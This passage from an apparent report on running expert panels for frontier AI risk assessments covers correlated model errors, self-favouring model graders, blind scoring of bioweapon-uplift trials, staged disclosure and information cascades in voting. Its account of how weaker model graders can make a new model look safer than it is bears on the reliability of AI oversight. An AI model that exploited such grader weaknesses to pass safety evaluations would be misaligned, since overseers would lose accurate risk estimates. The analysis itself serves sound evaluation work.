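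*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. People would share some of these errors too, because certain wrong answers are tempting to everybody, but shared errors still undermine a majority vote. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 percent of them.

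Forecasting is closer to what a risk panel does. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, a panel of three models is equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the contrast may be exaggerated because the study measures every forecast against the same outcome. A surprising event pushes all the errors in the same direction, and how often that happens depends on the questions. The models also shared a bias toward "yes", overstating its probability by 7 to 14 percentage points.

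*Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) used the same statistic to measure how closely errors were associated among people and among models. A value of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are as closely associated as possible. The average was 0.39 among people and 0.86 among models.

Most of these models are now old. Newer ones forecast better, but there is little reason to expect them to be more independent, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. Some models are exceptions and are worth looking for. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that the best combinations of forecasting models mixed accurate models that made different mistakes, and that xAI's Grok 4 contributed disproportionately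 because its predictions were less correlated with those of other leading models.

### Models as graders

A model that grades other models' answers can favour models similar to itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers without an answer key, then compared the grades with the graded models' scores on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama model, but on the multiple-choice versions the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. All nine graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, so barring a model from grading its own answers is too weak a rule.

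On one benchmark, *UDA* (2025) found that models' bias when grading their own answers ranged from 38 percent against those answers to 90 percent in their favour, so no standard discount will work for every grader. A model's high grades for its own answers can partly reflect better answers, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares those grades with reference judgments of the answers' quality.

Kim and colleagues found that a model used as the answer key overrates weaker models, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks their correct answers wrong where it would have erred. This problem matters more for dangerous capabilities because a new frontier model is often stronger than any available grader, so the error makes the new model look safer than it is. An expert's scoring guide should reduce the problem, but it may not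 remove favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Pombal and colleagues in which graders favoured models of their own family even when they graded against a rubric.

### Experts who consult the same assistant

Models can still influence a panel that excludes them if its members ask a chatbot about the briefing at home. If nine independent experts are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 90 percent of the time. Suppose they all consult the same assistant, which is right 75 percent of the time. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) weights each source by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for the assistant and log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 for each expert. An expert who disagrees with the assistant should therefore side with it. If all nine do so, each expert's accuracy rises from 70 to 75 percent,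 but the panel's falls from 90 to 75 percent.

Asking experts for probabilities instead of votes avoids much of this loss. An expert whose own evidence agrees with the assistant should report about 88 percent, and an expert whose evidence points the other way should report about 56 percent. Both would have voted the same way, but their probabilities show which way their own evidence pointed. Real people also defer less than the calculation assumes. In Lu and colleagues' data on judging news stories, the average person gave the AI less weight than their own impression, although a minority relied on it enough to follow it outright.

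Averaging experts' forecasts can give an AI assistant far more weight than any one expert. If ten experts each move halfway towards the same assistant's figure, that figure makes up half of the average and each expert's own makes up a twentieth. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, proposes shifting the assisted average towards or away from the average of the experts' unaided forecasts, which have to be collected first. In three laboratory experiments, the corrected average was at least as accurate as the assisted crowd, the unassisted crowd and the AI alone.

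Experiments find that an AI assistant narrows the spread of human answers, though this is not always harmful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions in 30 kinds of task. Chatting with an AI brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, even though the AI offered 63 percent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. But this is individual accuracy, which can improve without making the group's average more accurate.

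*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined shared errors among 576 medical novices learning to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Novices who had AI help during training made more errors in common than those who had it while doing the task. In a second experiment, AI help with earlier cases reduced the errors novices shared on later cases, which they diagnosed without it. Beginners tend to make the same mistakes, and a good assistant can correct those. Specialists on a risk panel share fewer such mistakes, so the assistant has less to correct and may mostly add errors of its own.

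*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reanalysed a large forecasting tournament and found that teammates, who saw each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people on different teams. People who had received the same training shared no extra errors. A chatbot that several panellists consult could link their errors in the same way that seeing each other's forecasts did. Spiro found no detectable influence of language models on the community forecasts at Metaculus, a forecasting site, but the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It compared forecasts from before November 2022 with forecasts from just after February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old.

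### Conditions for giving a model a seat

There are strong practical reasons to use models as panelists. Repeating the ransomware study took Lorenz and Fritz about eleven minutes per model and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1. They could also reword the ransom question and run it again without the panel remembering its first answers, as a human panel would have. After the rewording, every persona's opening estimate for the least capable AI was within 6 percent of $550,000. Each question can go to a fresh session with no memory of the previous one, which prevents one estimate from anchoring the next, though the answers may be inconsistent. But a fresh session still draws on what the model learned in training, so the errors it shares with other sessions and other models remain.

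Models can also be right where people are wrong. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that adding a single AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved the result, because people often knew the answer when the AI failed. The gain may not be the same size for AI risk, where judgments mostly can't be checked against confirmed answers as medical diagnoses can.

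AI models are cheap to add to a panel, so an organiser may add too many. Suppose the errors of ten human experts correlate at 0.3, which makes the experts equivalent to 2.7 independent judges. Suppose also that a model is as accurate as they are and its errors correlate with theirs at only 0.1. Giving the model one seat raises the effective number of judges to 3.0. Giving it ten seats, under ten personas that all give the same answers, lowers the number to 2.5, which is worse than leaving the model out. An organiser should average the personas' answers first and allow each base model at most one seat. Two models with highly correlated errors may deserve only one seat between them.

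The model under assessment, and others from the same developer, should neither estimate nor grade. Before any other model joins the panel, the organiser should try it on similar questions with known answers, once with the names of the tested systems and once without. If it does well only with the names, it shouldn't judge an unfamiliar model. The organiser should also compare a model grader's marks with human marks on a sample of the actual answers, particularly the best ones, which a weaker grader is most likely to mark as incorrect.

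Human members should record their first-round estimates before they use an AI assistant or see a model's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that collecting human and AI judgments separately and then combining them was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets it examined. Members who use an assistant afterwards should note which one. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, giving people different AI signals preserved more of their own information, so assigning members different assistants may be worthwhile, though the overlap between models limits the benefit.

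The panel's record should show the models' first-round estimates separately from the human ones and include the name of the base model beside each. Someone also needs to read the models' reasoning where the developer makes it available. In the Opus personas' answers to the ransom question, the written rationales mentioned only modest increases, and the $165,000 starting point appeared only in the reasoning traces.

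## Scoring evidence blind

Even a varied panel can make the same error if every member sees the same label on the evidence. Blind scoring means grading material without knowing who or what produced it, under which condition, or how others graded it. Suppose graders know which novices used a new model, expect their plans to be better, and add 5 points to each plan on a 96-point rubric. The model's measured benefit is then 5 points too large. Adding graders who share that expectation doesn't reduce the error.

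### What to hide from a judge

Blind scoring should at least hide which model or test condition produced an output, since a grader's hopes and expectations can both bias a score. A small trial in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared novices who used Beam, then unreleased, with novices who used another model, Kimi K3. Beam's users scored lower, and the report concluded that neither model gave novices material help towards a biological weapon. A developer has good reason to hope that its own model scores lower. The sample was small and had one large outlier, so grading a single plan slightly more strictly could change the ranking.

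Hiding the developer's conclusion guards against confirmation bias, the tendency to read mixed evidence as support for an answer you already have. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to an innocent man. Dror, Charlton and Péron recount in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006) that several other examiners, inside and outside the FBI, then verified the match. An examiner asked to verify a match already knows what a colleague concluded, just as an outside reviewer who starts with the developer's report already knows what the developer concluded.

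A rater's earlier scores can anchor later ones. Anthropic had biology experts red-team Claude Mythos 5.1 by trying to use it for harmful ends to find out how much it could help. Those who had also tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the new model equal or lower. They may well have been right, because the two models scored almost the same on a virology test. But a rater who remembers giving the last model a 2 may give another 2 to a model that deserves a 3.

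Hiding the other judges' scores prevents copying and so preserves procedural independence.

### How much a label can change

The cleanest experiment comes from peer review. For *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues worked with the editor of a finance journal, who invited more than 3,300 researchers to review one manuscript. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had written it together, so the team could truthfully show either name alone as corresponding author, or no name. The team kept the manuscript off the internet until it had all the reviews, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it.

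Some reviewers might accept an invitation because it names someone famous, so the main comparison used only the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations named no one.

| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers recommending rejection | Reviewers recommending acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Early-career researcher | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Nobel laureate | 23% | 59% |

Changing the name moved the rejection rate by 43 points on the same text. The experiment doesn't show which group judged the paper correctly, and the anonymous reviews could have been too harsh or too kind. It also used a single paper and an unusually strong label. But experts grading an uplift trial also read a long technical document and decide whether it is sound, so some of the effect probably carries over. It may be smaller, since "written with the newest model" may not impress a biologist as much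 as a Nobel prize impresses an economist. An organiser could test this at little cost by giving the same plans to two sets of graders under different labels.

Seeing authors' names seems to influence reviewers even when the authors aren't famous. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* analysed 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences. Newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the papers where reviewers could see authors' names, after allowing for the conference's size, age and reputation. But conferences choose their own reviewing rules, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

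The best-known forensic experiment, by Dror, Charlton and Péron, is much smaller. It tested five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience, who had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year without knowing when. A colleague gave each examiner a pair of prints, said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and told them to ignore that background and judge only the prints. Each pair actually came from a real case in which the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. Two other examiners, who knew nothing of the Madrid story, had confirmed all five matches. After being told the story, three of the five examiners called their pair a definite non-match, one found too little information to decide, and one repeated the original answer.

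Four out of five is a striking result, but a sample of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under a third of examiners to nearly all of them. The study also had no comparison group that re-examined its old prints without the story, so ordinary inconsistency may account for some of the changes. And few AI graders will be told anything as pointed as "the FBI got this one wrong".

*Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009), a later fingerprint experiment, found instead that background information affected laypeople more than experts and made the experts reluctant to declare a match. Experts who saw another examiner's conclusion gave fewer definite answers than a control group, and fewer wrong ones. Similar caution on a panel assessing dangerous capabilities carries a different risk from leaving a suspect unidentified, because a panel that can't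 decide may leave a dangerous model below its threshold.

In earlier laboratory work by Dror's group, emotional background information about a case swayed students comparing fingerprints only when the prints were unclear. If graders behave similarly, blinding will mainly affect the scores of borderline plans and will matter little for a plan with an obvious fatal mistake.

### Running a blind scoring exercise

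The organiser should write the rubric and decide what result would be worrying before anyone sees an output. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes criteria of this kind for trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, such as which stages of an attack a trial has to cover. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic used a 96-point rubric for written virology protocols. It included 18 "critical-failure gates", each a mistake that would ruin the procedure by itself. Anthropic would treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable.

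Next, someone who won't be grading removes identifying marks by replacing names with random codes, moving every plan into one template, and deleting timestamps, pasted chat and any mention of the tools a participant had. The same person shuffles the plans from all conditions together and withholds the list of codes from graders until the scores are final. It helps to add some plans from the previous model's trial. If graders score those plans lower than the earlier graders did, grading has become stricter, and comparing new scores with old ones would make the new model look weaker than it is.

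Expert red-teaming needs one more step. The people who develop a scenario with a model know that they used it, so other experts should grade the scenarios. The red-teamers can work with the new model and its predecessor under code names, which at least stops them from favouring a model because it has the higher version number.

At least two people should grade each item independently. In the red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. Each expert rated a scenario they had developed with the model. Because each scenario got only one rating, the third expert's score could reflect either a scenario that went badly or a harsh grader.

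Graders shouldn't discuss their differences until the organiser has measured them, since after the discussion they will agree by construction. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead when nearly every plan fails. Suppose two graders each judge 40 plans. Both reject 30, both pass 4, and they disagree about 6, with each passing 3 that the other rejects. They agree on 85 percent. But each passed only 7 plans, and two people handing out 7 passes at random would agree about 71 percent of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

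kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48.

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so these graders are only about halfway there.

Blinding doesn't guarantee reliable scores. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, trained raters graded documents in pairs without knowing the experimental condition or a language model's scores. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.21. Only 61 of the 96 documents received both ratings, so an organiser should recruit more graders than the plan requires.

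High agreement can also be a bad sign, because graders who know which plans came from the model share a cue that may bring their scores closer together while making them less accurate. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the graders could see. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to describe the grading process, including whether it was blind, and to report how far human graders agreed. They also want developers to point out any disagreement that bears on the conclusion about a model's abilities.

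After scoring, the organiser can check whether the blinding worked by asking graders to guess where each plan came from. With 24 plans, half from each of two conditions, a grader guessing at random will get 18 or more right about 1 percent of the time. Many correct guesses don't prove that identifying details leaked, because if the model helps, graders can guess correctly by assuming the better plans came from the condition with the model. Comparing guesses on plans with similar scores is a fairer test.

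### What recent assessments hid

The most careful blinding was in the laboratory trial of 153 novices whose results the forecasters had overestimated. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They hid participants' groups from the investigator, the statistician, the data analysts and all staff except two coordinators, who collected samples but had no part in the design, scoring or analysis. Participants used a secret code for their samples and a separate pseudonym, such as "Wise Wolf", for everything else. Because the two groups worked in separate spaces, a sample's arrival time could have revealed its group, so the team mixed the groups' samples and tested them in batches.

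Machines did most of the measuring, for example by counting living cells or sequencing DNA, which left little room for opinion. The blinding protected decisions about the rules. After the trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for producing virus to a fifth of the original, because the small volumes of material they had supplied made the original mark unrealistic. They did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favor either one. A separate committee of three, also blind, decided which participants had attended enough to count in a supporting analysis.

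Participants can't be blind, since they know whether they have a language model. Between the second and eighth weeks, those without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that theirs had. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) likewise finds that users' ratings of language models reflect expectations more than performance. Self-reports are a poor substitute for graded work. In a trial of Mythos 5, teams of non-experts reported moderate to high uplift at most steps of planning a biological attack, but according to Anthropic, stress-testing found critical gaps in all five of their plans.

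Uplift trials that grade written plans leave more to opinion than Hong and colleagues' laboratory measurements did, and developers have published less about who knew which participants had AI help. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported such a trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a bioweapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Anthropic describes the graders as biodefense experts. Using outside graders reduces the influence of the developer's staff, but an outside grader who knows which plans had help from Claude can still give those plans higher scores.

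Anthropic describes the rubric and the groups in the Mythos Preview protocol trial, but doesn't say whether graders knew which group a protocol came from. Such knowledge probably didn't matter for the main finding. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, so if the true average was below 1.8, graders would have had to report more than twice as many failures as there were. Graders' expectations could more easily have affected the comparison with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, because its users averaged 6.6 failures, a difference of only 2.3.

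In a second trial of the same model, ten biologists used it to write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, and several outside experts graded the plans independently. This protects procedural independence, but the graders had to say whether the model had "substantially uplifted" a plan, so they had to know that a model was involved. In a blind version, graders would judge only whether each plan would work, and the evaluators would measure uplift by comparing the scores with those of plans written without the model.

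Expert red-teaming is even further from blind scoring. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 describes the scenarios as "self-graded" by the experts who produced them, and experts rated their own scenarios again for Mythos 5.1. These experts know their scenarios best, but they may overrate them after hours of work. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, urged Anthropic to run larger human evaluations and to have independent parties assess the risk. If experts tend to overrate their own scenarios, separate graders would help more than a larger panel.

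An exercise on defending crops against an engineered disease came closer to blind scoring. Two teams with plant disease specialists and three with general microbiologists used Mythos 5.1, and the same graders scored all five. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. This suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise, and that any bias towards specialists had little effect on the scores.

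### Revealing context in stages

Some information biases one judgment but is essential to the next. Forensic scientists deal with this through sequential unmasking. An examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene without seeing the suspect's print, and records the mark's features and whether it is clear enough to use. The examiner then sees the suspect's print. The examiner can still change the first record within limits, but the changes stay visible. Case facts irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession, are revealed at the end or not at all.

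In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim found that examiners were more inclined to call a fingerprint mark suitable for comparison when they saw it beside a non-matching print than when they saw it alone. This happened even with very poor marks, which is a reason to have examiners assess the mark alone first.

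A panel on dangerous capabilities could work the same way. Members would first score the anonymous plans. They would then estimate the uplift after learning which condition each plan came from, how much time participants had, and whether the model's safeguards were on. Next they would see scores for earlier models, and finally the developer's conclusion. At each stage, they would write down a number before seeing anything further.

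Suppose one member puts the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 40 percent after seeing the test results, 45 percent after seeing earlier models' scores, and 20 percent after reading the developer's report. The organiser can ask the member what in the report caused the drop. If the report revealed a fault in a test, the member had good reason to lower the estimate. If it added only the developer's opinion, the 45 percent is the better record of the member's own judgment of the evidence. An organiser who collected only the final figure would not know that the report had changed the member's estimate.

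Staging has weaknesses. Members may cling to a number once they have written it down, and may give too much weight to whatever they see first. Staging also takes longer, so an organiser with little time should keep only the most important break, the one between seeing the evidence and seeing the developer's conclusion.

### Where blinding fails and where it fits

Removing names doesn't help much if graders can recognise the source from the content. Anthropic's red-teamers found that Mythos 5.1 tended to produce the same design however they prompted it, and in the trial of Mythos 5 all five non-expert teams chose the same class of agent. A grader who has read a few such plans will recognise the next one. Moving text into a template hides its style, but disguising the design as well would change what the graders are meant to judge.

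Blinding can also remove information that a judge needs, as it did when Lorenz and Fritz withheld names and descriptions from their model panels. A protocol that skips routine steps may be useless to a novice but adequate for a trained biologist, so graders should know who a plan is for even when they don't know who wrote it.

Blinding graders doesn't fix a bad rubric. On one virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable and below the 0.81 and 0.82 of two older models. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers, which often left out small steps that the rubric rewards, and didn't think the model had become less capable. Graders who followed that rubric faithfully would have taken off the same points, blind or not, so their agreement wouldn't have revealed the problem. One way to catch such a fault is to have an expert who didn't write the rubric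 rank a sample of answers without it. If that ranking differs sharply from the rubric's, the rubric needs work before anyone relies on the scores.

Grading test outputs is the panel task best suited to blinding, because the outputs are separate and numerous enough to shuffle, and graders rarely need to know which model produced them. An organiser who can afford only one safeguard should blind the grading, because every later judgment depends on these scores.

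Experts who translate test results into real-world risk need to know which model was tested, what tools it had and the conditions of the test. They don't need to see the developer's estimate or their colleagues' estimates until they have recorded their own.

A panel deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold needs most of that context too, but not the planned release date or the cost of stronger safeguards. Those facts don't change what the model can do, and they give members a reason to prefer one answer. The organiser could also include a coded file on an older model whose verdict is already settled. If the panel reaches a different verdict, its standard has probably shifted.

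Outside reviewers will know whose model they are reviewing, so staged disclosure is the realistic option for them. The developer would have to send its test data before its conclusions, in a form that reviewers can understand without the accompanying report. In an eleven-week investigation like METR's in autumn 2026, spending a few days on the data alone would take little of the available time. A reviewer who has only a week and needs the developer's report to make sense of the data may have to settle for writing down an estimate before reading the conclusion.

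## Collecting judgments all at once instead of in turn

Blind grading and staged disclosure keep members' judgments independent while they study the evidence, but a panel can lose that independence when it votes at the end. If the chair goes around the table asking whether the model has crossed the threshold, everyone after the first speaker votes knowing what somebody else concluded. Collecting the votes all at once avoids this and takes almost no extra effort. How much it helps depends on how members respond to the votes they hear before their own.

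### How two votes can silence a panel

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. This can produce an information cascade, a run of identical choices in which later people follow earlier ones regardless of their own evidence, so their choices no longer reveal it. This can happen even though everyone in the model reasons correctly and wants to be right, not to fit in or look competent.

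Suppose a panel votes in turn on whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold. Before anyone sees evidence, yes and no are equally likely. Each member has private evidence that points to the right answer 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A member who finds the two answers equally likely tosses a coin.

The first member has only her own evidence, so she votes with it. If she votes yes, the second member can infer that her evidence favored yes. If his evidence also favors yes, he votes yes. If it favors no, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and he tosses the coin.

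The third member has heard two yes votes, but her own evidence points to no. If the true answer is yes, the chance of hearing two yes votes was 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595, where the last term covers a second member whose evidence pointed to no but who voted yes after a coin toss. If the true answer is no, the chance was 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. Her own evidence would point to no 30 percent of the time if the true answer is yes and 70 percent of the time if it is no. The odds of yes are 0.595 × 0.3 to 0.195 × 0.7, which makes yes about 57 percent likely, so she votes yes.

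The third member would have voted yes whichever way her evidence pointed, so the fourth member learns nothing from her vote. He is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him. If the first two members had split, their evidence must have conflicted, and the third member would have relied on her own evidence.

With the same numbers, when the true answer is yes, the first two members both vote yes 59.5 percent of the time, both vote no 19.5 percent of the time, and split the other 21 percent. A split restarts the process, so the share of long sequences that settle on the wrong answer is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7 percent. A member voting alone would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so even the last person in a very long line gains only about 5 points of accuracy from hearing everyone else.

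The coin toss causes some of the wrong cascades, because a second yes vote might come from someone whose evidence pointed to no. If undecided members voted with their own evidence instead, two matching votes would always reflect two matching pieces of evidence, and the share of cascades that are wrong would fall to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or 15.5 percent.

| How members vote | Nine members: majority wrong | Twenty-five members: majority wrong |
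|---|---|---|
| In turn, tossing a coin when undecided | 25% | 25% |
| In turn, following their own evidence when undecided | 16% | 16% |
| All at once | 10% | 2% |

Adding members to a panel that votes in turn is almost a waste of money. It also makes a unanimous vote easy to misread. If nine members vote at once and all say yes, the odds that yes is right are (0.7/0.3)⁹, or about 2,000 to 1. If they vote in turn, nine yes votes follow automatically from the first two, and the odds are about 3 to 1. (The first figure is far too generous for a real panel, whose errors are correlated.)

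Cascades are fragile, since the third member was only 57 percent sure. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one new piece of public evidence, even slightly weaker than what each member already holds, can be enough to make the next member vote on her own evidence again. They also show that a slightly better-informed first speaker makes the panel less accurate. If the first member is right 72 percent of the time and the rest 70 percent, the second member should defer to her regardless of his own evidence. Everyone then follows her, and the panel is right 72 percent of the time instead of 75. Someone who is right more than about 75 percent of the time could break a mistaken cascade by speaking later, because her own evidence would outweigh the votes she had heard. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) notes that judges in the Sanhedrin,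 the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior.

A cascade can form even when the judges never meet. The 1992 paper gives the example of a manuscript submitted to one journal after another. A referee who learns that it has been rejected twice has reason to lean towards rejecting it again. The 2021 review cites evidence that transplant patients refuse good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue refused them. An outside evaluator who hears that the developer and another institute have both cleared a model is in much the same position as the third panel member.

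### What numbers and reasons preserve

The cascade depends on yes-or-no votes, which hide how sure each member is. Suppose five members hold evidence that points to yes, yes, no, no and no, in that order. If they vote in turn, all five vote yes, although most of the evidence points to no. If they instead state probabilities in turn, the first says 70 percent and the second 84 percent. The third, whose evidence points to no, says 70 percent, and the others can tell from the drop what her evidence was. The fourth says 50 percent. The fifth says 30 percent, which correctly reflects all five pieces of evidence.

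But averaging these numbers would mislead the organiser. The average is 61 percent, when it should be below one half, because every later estimate also includes the first two members' evidence. If the members had written down their numbers privately, they would have given 70, 70, 30, 30 and 30, which average 46 percent. Speaking in turn can work if the last member combines everything perfectly, but that is a lot to ask of whoever happens to speak last.

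The answer scale needs enough options. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues' 2021 review, the truth is 0 or 1, and people lose points equal to the squared distance between their answer and the truth. With three options (0, one half and 1) and evidence that is right 70 percent of the time, the first person expects to lose 0.30 by following her evidence and 0.25 by choosing the middle. She chooses the middle regardless of her evidence, and so does everyone after her. A panel that adds "unclear" to a yes-or-no ballot could therefore learn less. Going from three options to five reduces the typical error from 0.5 to less than 0.2. If the evidence is right only 51 percent of the time, however, even 49 options do no better than three. A scale from 0 to 100 is a sensible default for a panel with weak evidence, and takes no extra effort.

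The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model in 1992, in which people copy each other even though they can choose any number they like. As the 2021 review describes it, the right answer is a single point on a line, and a near miss earns nothing. Some people have no evidence, and others have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless. People copy because an earlier answer has some chance of being exactly right, while a slightly adjusted one has almost none. Experts asked to name the one step that holds attackers back face a similar choice. Someone who isn't sure may as well name the step the first speaker named, so these answers should also be collected in writing before anyone speaks.

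If members voting in turn could see each other's evidence as well as their votes, a long enough sequence of them would eventually settle on the right answer. Giving reasons shares some of that evidence. A member might say that she is voting yes because of the first two speakers, although her own test of the model failed, and later members can then take the failed test into account. Most committees do ask for reasons, so a theoretical model in which members see only votes probably overstates how much information they lose. But a member who has already decided to follow the others may mention only the reasons that support her vote, and later members then won't hear about the failed test.

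### What happened in the laboratory

The cascades that the model predicts for perfect reasoners have also formed among real people in laboratory experiments. In Anderson and Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), participants each saw a private draw from one of two urns, then took turns announcing which urn they thought it was, and earned money for a correct guess. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made it rational to follow them. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment, added versions that used majority rule or rewarded conformity, and also observed substantial cascades.

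Still, people follow others less than they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments. The average participant went against their own draw only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above 1 to 1 should have been enough. When following others would have paid better, most people stuck with their own evidence. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the quality of the draws from the data when the true figures were known. Using the true figures, they found that people still followed others too little, but by a significantly smaller margin.

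This stubbornness helps a panel. When they are undecided, people who trust their own evidence a little too much follow it instead of tossing a coin, which moves the panel from the first row of the table above to the second. A third member who hears two matching votes against her own evidence then faces odds of 2.3 to 1 against it, just past Weizsäcker's tipping point of 2 to 1, so she follows the votes. Any tipping point between 1 to 1 and 2.3 to 1 gives the same result, so the dispute over its exact size hardly matters here. Nine such people voting in turn would reach a wrong majority about 16 percent of the time, still well above the 10 percent for voting at once.

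The urn experiments may also understate how much experts defer, because participants knew exactly how reliable everybody's draw was. A panel member has to guess how much the others know, and a biologist listening to two machine learning researchers may overestimate their knowledge.

*Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, by Frey and van de Rijt, used questions closer to ordinary judgment. Groups of about a dozen people answered two-option questions, such as which of two shapes was larger or who painted a picture. In one condition they could see how many earlier members had chosen each answer, and in the other they couldn't. On the 25 questions that most people could answer alone, the majority was correct 160 times out of 200 in groups that saw earlier answers, compared with 179 times in independent groups. The independent groups did better in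 seven of the eight sessions and tied in the eighth.

Individual answers, meanwhile, became more accurate when people could see earlier ones. The same happens in the cascade model, where later members' accuracy rises from 70 percent to about 75 percent, while the accuracy of a nine-member panel's majority vote falls from 90 percent to 75. If a chair asked members whether hearing the others had helped them, they would truthfully say yes, even though the panel as a whole had become less accurate.

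The figures for those 25 questions are slightly biased toward independence, because Frey and van de Rijt picked them by how well people did without seeing anyone else's answers. On the five questions that most people got wrong alone, groups that saw earlier answers did better, with 23 correct majorities out of 40 compared with 14 for independent groups. Across all 30 questions, the independent groups were ahead by about 4 percentage points instead of almost 10.

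In a second experiment, online groups of up to 100 people answered questions one after another. Early mistakes on easy questions eventually disappeared, but when an early majority was wrong on a difficult question, the group did not tend to correct it. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is usually a difficult question, and panels have fewer than 100 members, so early mistakes have fewer chances to be corrected.

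### When the drug committees changed their rule

The main evidence from real experts comes from the FDA advisory committees discussed earlier in connection with members' financial ties. Until the summer of 2007, the chair called on members one at a time to announce and explain their votes. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member called on replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." From 1 August 2007, members voted simultaneously, normally by pressing electronic buttons, and announced and explained their votes only after the tally. The agency cited Banerjee's work as one reason for the change.

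Newham and Midjord (2021) examined 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014 in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*. Votes were unanimous on 48 percent of questions when members voted in turn and 29 percent when they voted all at once. After they adjusted for the type of question and member, a member's vote matched the preceding one about 6 percentage points more often when members voted in turn. Neither difference proves herding, because experts also agree when the evidence is clear.

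To separate the two, Newham and Midjord fitted a model in which some members vote only on their own evidence and others also consider the votes they have heard. About half the members were in the second group. They then simulated the same members, with the same evidence, under both rules. About 9 percent of votes cast in turn were herd votes, meaning the member would have voted the other way without hearing the earlier votes. This share is much smaller than half because earlier votes often agree with a member's own evidence or are too weak to overturn it.

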